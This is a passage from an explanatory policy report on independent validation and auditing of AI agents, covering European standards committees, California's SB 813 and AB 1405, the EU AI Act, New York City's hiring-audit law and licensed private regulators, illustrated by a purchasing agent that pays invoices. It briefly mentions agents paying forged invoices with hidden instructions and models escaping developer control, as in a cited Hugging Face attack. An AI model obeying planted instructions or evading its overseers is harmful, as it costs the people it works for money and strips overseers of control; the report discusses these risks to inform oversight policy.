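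The hardest choice is whether to set a passing score or only require vendors to publish their results. A small company can understand "passed" more easily than a confidence interval. But the same score can be too strict for one customer and too lax for another. With a 0.1% error rate, 50 of every 50,000 payments a year would be wrong. Those would total $30,000 if the average invoice were $600, and $2.5 million if it were $50,000. A passing score also gives a vendor no reason to improve once it has passed.

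Disclosure avoids having to guess the right passing score, but it only helps people who can use the figures and choose another product. It doesn't help a supplier whose invoice goes unpaid, because the supplier didn't choose the agent. A reasonable compromise would be to standardise the test and the form of the report now, and to fix a passing score only for things that should never happen, such as an unapproved payment above the limit. Buyers would set their own maximum rate for other errors until there is enough experience to agree on one. The OECD article adds that evaluators need better ways to explain results to business users and to the individuals affected, while keeping proprietary information confidential.

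### Who sits on the committee

It can be hard to find out who is making these choices. One example is JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and Commission officials attend as observers but do not draft or vote.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that, according to a 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Outsiders cannot check this, because the results are on a platform that requires a login and shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a company can pay someone to attend every meeting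 while a volunteer comes to a few. Some of the "independents" may be consultants with industry clients, which is why the campaigners want consultants to name their clients.

The Commission opposes applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee. They require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that build AI systems and deprive the committee of their technical knowledge. This is a strong argument against excluding companies, but it doesn't justify keeping their employees' affiliations secret. The Commission says it held no documents showing those affiliations, and that someone would have to assess how publishing the committee's membership would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. It also opposes releasing minutes, agendas and experts' contributions. It argues that these are not part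 of EU law, so no overriding public interest requires disclosure, and that releasing them would harm the two bodies' commercial interests.

In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, notes that the public cannot see the committee's agendas, minutes or membership. She calls this significant because the finished standards become part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. In November she asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A contributor to the AI Standards Hub, a British information site, describes having to rely on insider access or fragments of minutes to follow the work, and has built a free public tracker.

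Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind California's law on AI auditors, has called on countries and leading AI companies to create standards committees. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. Evaluators' experience would be useful in writing these standards, but they would be setting rules for their own work.

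### What taking part costs

The main burden of taking part is time. If an expert spends 40 days a year on meetings and drafts, a standard that takes three years requires 120 days. A large AI company can easily spare that much staff time, but for someone at a trade union it is more than half a working year, and several standards may be in progress at once.

The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise struggle to attend:

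| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year, for all standards work | Role in AI standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions |
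| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness and joins several working groups |

These organisations have influenced standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that ANEC contributed to the first AI Act standard from the beginning. A Commission evaluation found that EU money covers most of their costs, but they still struggle with the length of the process, the expense and a lack of specialist skills. The grants also have to cover work on every product that Europe standardises. If an expert costs €100,000 a year, the unions' grant pays for fewer than four people to follow all of that work.

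Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. Commenting takes little effort, but by then the committee has settled the structure, so it can correct a sentence much more easily than it can add a missing subject.

### Which harms drop out

If only vendors, buyers and validators wrote the standard for purchasing agents, they could easily write one that protects only the buyer. Suppose an agent handles 40,000 invoices a year from large suppliers and holds back 1% of them for checking. It also handles 10,000 from small suppliers, whose invoices have unusual layouts, and holds back 20% of those. The overall rate is 4.8%, which may look tolerable, but 2,000 of the 2,400 held invoices come from small suppliers, for whom a late payment can be serious. The vendor has little reason to fix this because its customer, the buyer, isn't complaining and may even benefit from keeping its money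 longer.

| Who is absent | What the standard may overlook | A clause that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Small suppliers | The agent delays their payments far more often | Report held invoices separately by size of supplier |
| The employee who approves large payments | She has one minute for each payment and takes the blame for mistakes | Test her approval step at the pace she normally works |
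| Sole traders | Logs keep their home addresses and bank details for years | Set a date for deleting personal details |

The last row conflicts with the wish for complete logs, which is a good reason to involve both sides in writing the standard. A security specialist will tend to ask for longer retention, while someone who represents sole traders will ask who can read the records and when they are deleted.

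Whether a standard is usable can depend on whose risk it addresses. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system and concluded that it could not, because the standard and the Act have fundamentally different objectives and meanings of "risk". ISO's management standards commonly define risk in relation to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a vendor can reduce its own risk by adding a disclaimer to its contract without helping an unpaid supplier.

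The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. A standard for the purchasing agent could be too narrow in the same way if it counted only wrong payments.

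Affected people can contribute to a standard without all becoming standards experts. Kim and colleagues' framework covers end users and affected communities, and a committee could likewise interview 20 small suppliers before deciding what counts as a failure. This would cost far less than three years of meetings, though someone on the committee would still have to defend the findings when the drafting gets difficult.

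### Would a standard freeze immature methods?

A serious objection to writing a standard now is that nobody yet knows how to test agents well, so it could lock in poor methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. The flawed benchmarks described earlier support his point. A standard that required a certain score on one of them would have rewarded agents for the benchmark's errors.

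Europe's experience gives the objection some support, but mainly shows the danger of writing standards slowly. The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. They were due by August 2025. The first, EN 18286, on quality management, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A vendor that changes its model every two months would go through 19 models in the 38 months between request and adoption.

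Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject, attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requests for standards in areas without established practice. He also points out that such delays are common. The revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) names late standards as one reason why complying with the AI Act proved more burdensome than expected. The EU therefore postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which also delays the protection those duties were meant to give people. The postponement is 16 months for stand-alone uses such as hiring and 12 months for AI in regulated products, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains.

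CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards in October 2025. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The measures could hurt consumer groups and unions most, since their objections may have to wait for a second edition while companies build products to the first.

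AIUC-1 is at the other extreme, because AIUC revises it every quarter. At that pace, a standard could go through 12 revisions in 38 months. Frequent revision helps a standard keep up with new attacks, such as new ways to hide instructions in an invoice. But two agents certified nine months apart may have met quite different requirements, so a certificate should state the edition used. Frequent revision also favours organisations with enough staff to read four drafts a year, and a small suppliers' association probably doesn't have enough.

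The freezing objection therefore justifies keeping particular tests and passing scores out of the permanent text, but not delaying the rest of the standard, because an agent will need an owner, a log and a way to stop it whatever model it runs on. EN 18286 is consistent with this. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for managing, documenting and controlling an AI system throughout its life, in any sector.

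A common standard could have a stable core that a broad committee reviews every few years, and an annex of tests that a smaller technical group updates each quarter. If the tests change, a fall in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.05% could mean a better agent or an easier test. Validators could tell which by keeping a secret set of invoices unchanged between editions. The core should also specify who may change the annex. Otherwise, the technical group could quietly drop the count of delayed payments that small suppliers had fought to include.

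### Recognition across borders

A vendor that sells the purchasing agent in Europe, the United States and Singapore could need three validations of the same product. At $300,000 each, the second and third would cost another $600,000 and might reveal nothing new.

Governments are not yet close to solving this. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, from the transatlantic think tank CEPA, describes overlapping efforts by the G7, the EU, the US Commerce Department and the United Nations as a "cacophony". An international network of AI safety institutes has existed since 2024. Jefferson Public Radio reports, citing the Finnish foreign ministry, that nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, but a country can support evaluations without accepting another country's results.

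Test results should be the easiest to share across borders. If a validator in Singapore ran 3,000 invoices through an agent and recorded every payment, a buyer in Germany could use much of that evidence and add a smaller test with German suppliers and bank formats. Sharing certificates is harder because the German buyer would have to trust whoever accredited the validator. Getting one country's law to accept another's standard is harder still. Even an international standard may not qualify, as when the EU rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for its quality management requirement.

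Privacy regulation offers a partial model. BBB certifies companies under the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a scheme that supports transfers of personal data between countries. An equivalent for agents would need some protection against vendors seeking the most lenient country, just as they might seek the most lenient auditor. Participating countries could repeat a random sample of one another's tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat, and stop accepting results from any validator whose figures the repeat tests don't confirm.

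### Certification as a way onto other companies' platforms

A common certificate could also affect which websites and services an agent may use. Suppose a supplier takes orders only through its website, and a customer wants its purchasing agent to use the account its employees already use. The website bans automated users. The ban may prevent fraud and overload, or it may just keep customers looking at the site's advertisements.

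*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses who should decide, using an economic model with three parties: the user, the agent's provider and the platform. If the platform decides, it can wait until the others have spent money adapting the agent to its site, then demand a share of the benefit or block access. Economists call this hold-up, and it discourages the others from making that investment.

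The model divides the benefit by Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join. In a simplified case, the agent creates $1.8 million of value. If the user, the provider and the platform must all agree, each gets $600,000. If the platform can't refuse and adds nothing further, the user and the provider get $900,000 each. A provider that must first spend $700,000 on adapting the agent would therefore do so only in the second case.

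If users had an unconditional right to send in agents, providers would spend too little on safety, because an agent may overload the site or expose other people's data and its provider won't bear the full cost. Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation" as a compromise. The platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it could still exclude an agent without a certificate. To qualify, the agent would have to show that the user authorised it and can withdraw permission. It would also have to leave records that others can audit, respect limits on the number of requests, collect no more data than it needs and reduce security risks. It could do only what the user's own account allows.

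Their simulations favour this arrangement, but use illustrative numbers rather than estimates from a real dispute. The best rule also depends on the platform. They find a stronger case for platform control where other people's privacy or the security of the whole system is at stake, as on a social network.

The proposal and the seven requirements both cover identity, limits, logs and the power to stop the agent, but they differ on whom the tests protect. A certificate for platform access could show that the purchasing agent behaves well on a supplier's website without showing that it pays the right account, so a buyer would still need the error rate.

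If agents needed the certificate to access valuable platforms, their providers would have more to gain from a lenient validator. A platform with its own purchasing agent would also have a reason to join the standards committee and argue for requirements that its rivals would find expensive to meet. If the committee kept its members' employers secret, outsiders could not easily detect this conflict of interest.

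## Legal routes: voluntary, rewarded and required validation

A website that admits only certified agents gives vendors a commercial reason to get certified, and governments can add a legal one. They can ask companies to promise audits, reward companies that get them, or require them. Six companies have promised audits in an accord with the White House. California rewards audits under SB 813. Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers, the EU's AI Act requires an assessment of high-risk systems, and New York City has enforced an audit requirement for hiring tools since 2023.

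| Rule | Who must be validated | By whom | Against what | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six signatories | An external auditor, not defined | No common standard | None in law |
| California's SB 813 | Nobody | An auditor the company chooses | Standards that the state will identify | The audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit |
| EU AI Act | Makers of high-risk systems | Usually the maker itself, sometimes an outside body | The Act's own requirements | No lawful sale without it, and fines |
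| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring tools | An independent auditor | A calculation of bias, with no passing score | Fines |

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on self-policing AI development on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump described it as morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the federal approach the executives endorsed as self-regulation rather than government oversight.

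Critics object that the accord does not define the auditor. Some of them sell audits and would gain from a stricter definition, but their objection is reasonable. A signatory could give a team like METR's six months of access to its internal systems, or pay an accounting firm to confirm that the board committee had met, and describe either one as its external auditor.

A promise can still have some legal effect, because US consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers. But a regulator would have to show that the company broke a specific promise, and promising only "an external auditor" commits a company to very little. The accord also leaves out most companies that sell agents. The vendor of the purchasing agent hasn't signed it, and an audit of the model's developer would not cover the vendor's payment limits.

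### What SB 813 offers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates a category of state-approved auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO). According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, sell or use an AI system in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

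The state's Government Operations Agency will choose the IVOs. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether each applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, taking into account faults such as misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

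An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but its fee may not depend on the result. This prevents companies from paying extra for a good result, but it would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where the market rate was too low to pay for honest work. SB 813 also does not stop a company from choosing the most lenient IVO or switching to another after a bad report.

The law also leaves the public with little information about how strict each IVO is. Every IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, its funding and any changes in its governance, and may redact details such as trade secrets. The report doesn't have to include results, such as how many systems the IVO examined or how many had serious faults.

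Companies have a strong position in the process for identifying standards. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it has to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate". It could therefore easily fail to hear from a small supplier whose invoices the purchasing agent keeps delaying.

The agency must accept existing audits that meet the law's requirements, to avoid duplication. According to a law firm's summary published by Mondaq (2026), this should save money for companies that already have audits based on ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, after a check for gaps. The agency will have to check carefully, because neither requires an outside test of the agent's behaviour.

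### How much an audit helps in court

The law rewards audits in one sentence near its end. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, "the fact that an audit has been performed" to a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but does not settle it. Mondaq's summary calls the provision's exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The sentence concerns performing an audit, not passing one, and doesn't specify which side the audit helps. Suppose an auditor finds that the purchasing agent pays 20% of the forged invoices that get past the email filter. The vendor does nothing, and a year later a fraudster takes $180,000 from a customer in 40 payments. The vendor can cite the audit as evidence of care, but the customer can use it to show that the vendor knew about the fault. An audit is therefore most useful in court to a vendor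 that fixes what the auditor finds.

The benefit extends beyond developers, since the sentence also covers lawsuits over modifying or using an AI system. If a customer gave the agent wider permissions and a supplier then sued the customer over an unpaid invoice, the customer could rely on an audit of its own settings. The customer might not need an IVO, because the sentence refers only to an audit that follows an identified standard. But an audit completed before the agency has identified any standards would probably not qualify.

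The provision may change little in practice. US courts already tend to let defendants in negligence cases show that they followed accepted standards, without treating this as proof of reasonable care. A company's lawyers could have presented a good audit before SB 813, though some companies may find an explicit provision reassuring.

### How the protection shrank

The bill originally offered a much larger reward. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes an earlier version, under which California's Attorney General would have designated private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) for three years at a time. An MRO would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn the certificate from any that stopped meeting its requirements. Each MRO's plan for reducing risk would have had to cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape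 their developer's control.

If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the court would have started from a rebuttable presumption that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have needed evidence to overcome it. Under the final law, the court considers the audit along with everything else. The presumption might not have helped the purchasing agent's vendor much, because money paid to the wrong account may not count as property damage.

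Legislators then replaced the MROs with IVOs under a new state commission and dropped the presumption. In June 2026, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026), McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced that they were amending SB 813 and AB 1405, her bill on registering auditors, so that the two would work together. The final version of SB 813 also dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency.

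### The case for and against protecting audited companies

Legal protection gives companies a reason to be audited without a government requiring it. It also reduces a deterrent. Without protection, a cautious lawyer might advise a vendor not to commission an audit, because a customer can later use the audit report against the vendor.

The main argument against protection is that it can reward vendors for being audited without making the product safer. In the insurance example above, each customer of the purchasing agent had a 5% chance a year of losing $1 million, and a good validation cut that chance to 2%. Suppose the vendor would pay for 60% of such losses without a legal presumption of reasonable care and for 30% with one.

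| | Chance of the loss each year | Chance that the vendor pays for it | Vendor's average cost per customer | Customer's average loss after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit, no presumption | 5% | 60% | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Lenient audit, with presumption | 5% | 30% | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Rigorous audit, with presumption | 2% | 30% | $6,000 | $14,000 |

A lenient audit saves the vendor $15,000 per customer, so it would cover a $300,000 fee once the vendor had 20 customers. Those customers would be worse off than with no audit. A rigorous audit benefits both sides. In this example, customers gain only if the audit brings the risk below about 2.9%, because they now bear 70% of each loss instead of 40%.

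The presumption also weakens the vendor's reason to reduce the risk. Cutting it from 5% to 2% would save the vendor $18,000 per customer without the presumption but only $9,000 with it. The numbers are made up, but the incentive will weaken whenever protection depends on having an audit and not on what the audit achieves.

The presumption would also be hard to overcome, because a customer would have to show what the vendor did wrong, and most of the proof would be in the vendor's test results and internal messages. A company with a large legal budget might obtain these records, but a sole trader waiting for a $600 payment wouldn't try to.

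Legislators could reduce these problems by attaching conditions to the protection. It could cover only the version and claims that the validator tested, and apply only if the vendor had fixed the faults in the report and someone else had chosen the validator. A presumption of reasonable care would be much easier to defend with all of these conditions. California's final wording avoids most of the danger because it offers very little protection, but that also gives a vendor little reason to spend $300,000.

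### Registering the auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, covers auditors whether or not they want to become IVOs. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will publish a list of registered auditors, give each one a number to show in its advertising, and let anyone report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the list and refer the case to the Attorney General.

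According to Mondaq's summary, an audit report must include the scope, results, limitations and remedies for any faults found, and the auditor must keep its records for at least ten years. The announcement about Bretton AI's agents left out most of these details about the audit, so these rules would have improved it. But the law requires the auditor to give the report to the company, which doesn't help buyers if the company keeps it private.

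One independence rule is weaker in the final law than in an earlier version. The earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends, which the waiting period proposed by Brundage and colleagues would prevent. In the other direction, someone who was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before working on the audit.

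Registered auditors also must not have any financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. This could well rule out a firm that delivers the vendor's product to its own clients, as Kaufman Rossin does with Bretton's. But licensed accountants in good standing are treated as meeting some of the independence requirements, because the state's accountancy board already regulates them. So whether such a firm could do the audit might depend on the accountancy rules.

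The registry may have little effect on the purchasing agent. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. No California law sets a maximum error rate for paying invoices, so a firm that measured the error rate for a buyer would probably not need to register, but an auditor who checked a vendor's compliance with a state privacy law probably would.

At a hearing on the bill, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the registry premature because there were no objective standards for judging audit quality. According to Citizen Portal, which summarises public meetings, she warned that a registry without such standards would create distrust. The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but her objection resembles the problem of accrediting validators before test standards exist. Under SB 813, the state is supposed to identify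 standards, but a registered auditor who doesn't apply to be an IVO only has to describe its procedures and refer to existing standards.

Cost may also be a problem. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final version may cost less because it drops some of the agency's duties. If fees had to cover $5 million a year and only 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000, which a small non-profit evaluator could hardly afford.

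### What the executive order adds

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the agency to carry them out faster (Executive Order N-9-26). The agency now has to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813.

Sources give conflicting dates for the registry's new deadline. Mondaq's summary gives both 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency must complete key work on the registry by 1 December. The later date also fits better with Newsom's description. The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes him as moving the oversight of auditors up "by a full year", and December is 13 months before the original deadline, while May is 20 months before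 it. Auditors can presumably register from the new deadline onwards, but Mondaq's summary still gives 1 January 2029 as the date when unregistered auditors must stop.

The order also began work on stricter rules. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists four changes to state law for experts to consider:

- Frontier AI companies would have an IVO on site to carry out regular audits.
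- The safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that these companies already file would need independent verification.
- Frontier models would have an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", and an IVO would keep checking that it works.
- The incidents that companies must report would include losing control of a model, as in the Hugging Face attack.

The first three proposals would make SB 813's optional auditors compulsory for a few large companies. The governor cannot do this alone, because the proposals involve changing state law. State officials had until 16 November 2026 to submit recommendations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as advisers.

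The governor's first announcement also refers once to third parties writing the companies' safety plans, though its detailed list mentions only verifying them. A validator that wrote a plan could not judge it impartially, and AB 1405 prohibits registered auditors from evaluating their own earlier work.

It is unclear whether the state would go further and require a kill switch. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. A shutoff at the developer would be too broad for the purchasing agent, because a customer that notices false payments needs to stop its own agent within minutes and has no reason to shut down the model for everyone else.

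### Compulsory audits in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's current law by requiring large frontier developers to have an annual third-party audit from 2028. These audits could still miss a dangerous model unless the auditor also checked what happened between them.

A company that rents a model to build an agent is not a frontier developer. California's earlier law on frontier AI, SB 53, indicates the size of company such laws are meant for. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The purchasing agent's vendor would meet neither condition. An audit of the model's developer could still help the vendor's customers by uncovering careless testing of new models.

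California requires audits in one narrow area. SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits. This suggests that legislators find it easier to require an audit when they can name the people at risk and the kind of product. A law could require audits of payment agents in the same way, but it would have to name a specific harm, such as money sent to a false account.

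### How the EU AI Act uses outside validators

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, managing workers, judging creditworthiness and some kinds of biometric identification. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. The maker must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, but this doesn't always involve an outside assessor.

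| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, with the European standards fully applied | The maker or an outside body, as the maker prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems on the list | An outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever already assesses that kind of product, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

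The dates come from the 2026 amendment discussed above. When the maker does the assessment, which is a first-party check, it compares its quality management system and technical documents with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. A maker that gets the assessment wrong can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so it has a good reason to be careful. But a customer who sees the mark on a hiring tool cannot conclude from it that an outsider tested the tool.

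Makers of biometric systems must use an outside body to assess those systems until the relevant standards exist. After that, a maker that follows the standards in full can do the assessment itself. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce the amount of outside validation, although it would give makers clearer rules to follow.

The Act also requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. If the system continues to learn after it is sold, changes that the maker described and assessed at the start do not count as substantial. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar change plans for medical devices.

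### The purchasing agent under each law

An agent that only reads and pays a company's invoices is probably outside the Act's high-risk category, but a small change in what it does could bring it in. For example, if some suppliers want payment in advance, the vendor might add a feature that rates whether a sole trader is creditworthy. The Act lists judging an individual's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the agent would probably become high-risk from December 2027. Checking whether a sole trader's invoice is forged would not have this effect, because the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

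The customer can also change the agent's status by using it for a new purpose. Suppose the finance director starts using the agent to rate the employee who approves large payments, by how fast she works and how many errors she misses. Monitoring and evaluating workers is also on the list. If the vendor never intended this use, the customer would take on the maker's legal duties, even though it cannot inspect the model and may not have the technical documents.

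Neither change would require an outside validator. The vendor would do its own assessment of the credit feature, and the customer would have to assess the new use of the agent.

| What the purchasing agent does | Where | Does the law require an outside validator for the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays invoices | California | No, but an audit may help in a lawsuit |
| Pays invoices | Illinois | No, though the model's developer may need an annual audit |
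| Pays invoices | EU | No |
| Rates sole traders' creditworthiness | EU | No, the vendor assesses it from December 2027 |
| Rates the employee who approves payments | EU | No, the customer may have to assess it from December 2027 |

The contract is therefore more useful than the law for a buyer in any of these places. A large company can insist on the tests and re-tests described earlier, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

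### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 makes an audit with a narrow scope compulsory. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tools.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

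impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. It requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, and the city does not certify that the tool is fair. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool, though it might then face a lawsuit under other anti-discrimination laws.

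For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required information from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs.

Employers have a lot of room to decide whether a tool counts. It counts only if it replaces or substantially assists human decisions, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer can argue that a recruiter makes the real decision and that the tool's score is just one factor. An employer that concludes its tool is exempt doesn't have to publish anything, so outsiders can't tell a lawful exemption from a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

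A law about payment agents could easily have the same gap. If it required audits only for agents that release payments without human approval, a user could avoid them by having an employee click "approve" on every payment without reading the invoices. A better law would cover any agent that can start a payment and require every user to file a short statement, even if only to explain why it claims an exemption. The regulator could then check a random sample.

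The city did not fill this gap with active enforcement. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in its first two years of enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

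Low fines are probably not the main reason for this. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day counts separately, so a year of violations could become expensive. Candidates can rarely complain about a tool they don't know about, so a regulator that waits for complaints will find few violations. The Gujarat experiment had a list of the plants that had to submit audits, which made a missing audit easy to notice.

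These results are a reason to write mandates carefully, but they don't mean every mandate will fail. The largest AI developers are few and well known, so Illinois will find it much easier to see which of them have not been audited. The quality of the audits may be harder to judge. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to design, and making them compulsory doesn't make them easier to design.

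### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Newsom adviser Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggest that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one of them. The government would set the required outcomes, and the regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving them. Anthropic would be among the regulated companies, so Clark may have an interest in letting companies choose their regulator.

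A government might require purchasing agents to make no more than 1 wrong payment per 1,000 invoices and leave no more than 2% of genuine invoices unpaid. One private regulator might test each new version of an agent on forged invoices, while another might monitor live payments and stop the agent when something looked wrong. Each vendor would choose one regulator and follow its rules. The government would license both regulators, check their results and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose vendors kept missing the targets.

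This plan is attractive because governments may not be able to hire enough people who understand agents or revise their rules fast enough. A private regulator could update its tests every month without waiting for a legislature. The early version of SB 813 was similar, with the MROs as private regulators. However, it relied on legal protection to attract companies, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy a private regulator's services.

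One objection is that regulators would compete to be lenient. If one regulator demands 3,000 test invoices and another accepts 300, a vendor will save money by choosing the second. The vendor gains even more from leniency when it must buy a licence to operate rather than just a certificate for its website.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise the private regulators and judge them by results. This approach suits frequent failures. If 20 vendors each handle 50,000 invoices a year, their regulator oversees a million payments. The difference between 1,000 and 3,000 wrong payments would be clear within months if customers reported them honestly.

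It works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one have 20 clients each, and the yearly chance of a catastrophic failure is 1% for each of the strict regulator's clients and 3% for each of the lenient one's. Over five years, the strict regulator would see one failure on average and the lenient one would see three. But the lenient regulator would have about a 20% chance of seeing at most one, which would make its record look at least as good as the strict regulator's average. The government might not notice the difference until after a disaster.

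A government could deal with this by checking the regulators' work directly as well as their results. It could repeat some of their tests without notice, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. For the most dangerous kinds of agent, it could also assign each vendor to a regulator at random. Random assignment would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but regulators could still compete for a larger share of assignments by catching more of the faults that the repeat tests find.

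## Keeping information moving between developers, validators, regulators and the public

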